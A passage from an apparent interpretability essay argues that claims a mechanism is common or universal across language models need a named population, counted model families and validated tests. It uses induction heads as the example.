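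A claim that a mechanism is common is a claim about a proportion, so it needs a named population, such as open-weight models with more than a billion parameters released since 2024. Researchers should count families instead of individual models, apply the same test to each, and report the failures. If they can't sample at random, they can include families that differ in ways that might matter, such as dense and mixture-of-experts models, or models with standard and grouped-query attention. The test also has to work on each model. Before concluding that Llama 3.1 8B has no decisive heads, for example, a researcher could check whether the same method finds a mechanism the model is known to have. None of the studies of the default models meets this whole standard. The comparison of 17 models comes closest, but it draws them from a few families and doesn't name a population.

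No number of successes can establish that a mechanism is universal. Even if 59 randomly chosen model families all had it, 5% of families could still lack it. One careful counterexample would refute the claim. A universal claim therefore also needs a reason to expect the mechanism in any model trained to predict text.

Trott thinks induction heads are especially promising in this respect. Text often contains repeated sequences, so a model that can continue them will predict the next token better, and an induction head continues them by working directly on tokens. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths. Trott knows of no study that has checked whether the heads' weights are also similar.

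This kind of explanation also suggests where exceptions might be. If induction heads form because text repeats itself, they should form later, or not at all, in a model trained on text with very little repetition. If they form because attention makes copying easy, a network without attention might copy by a different mechanism.
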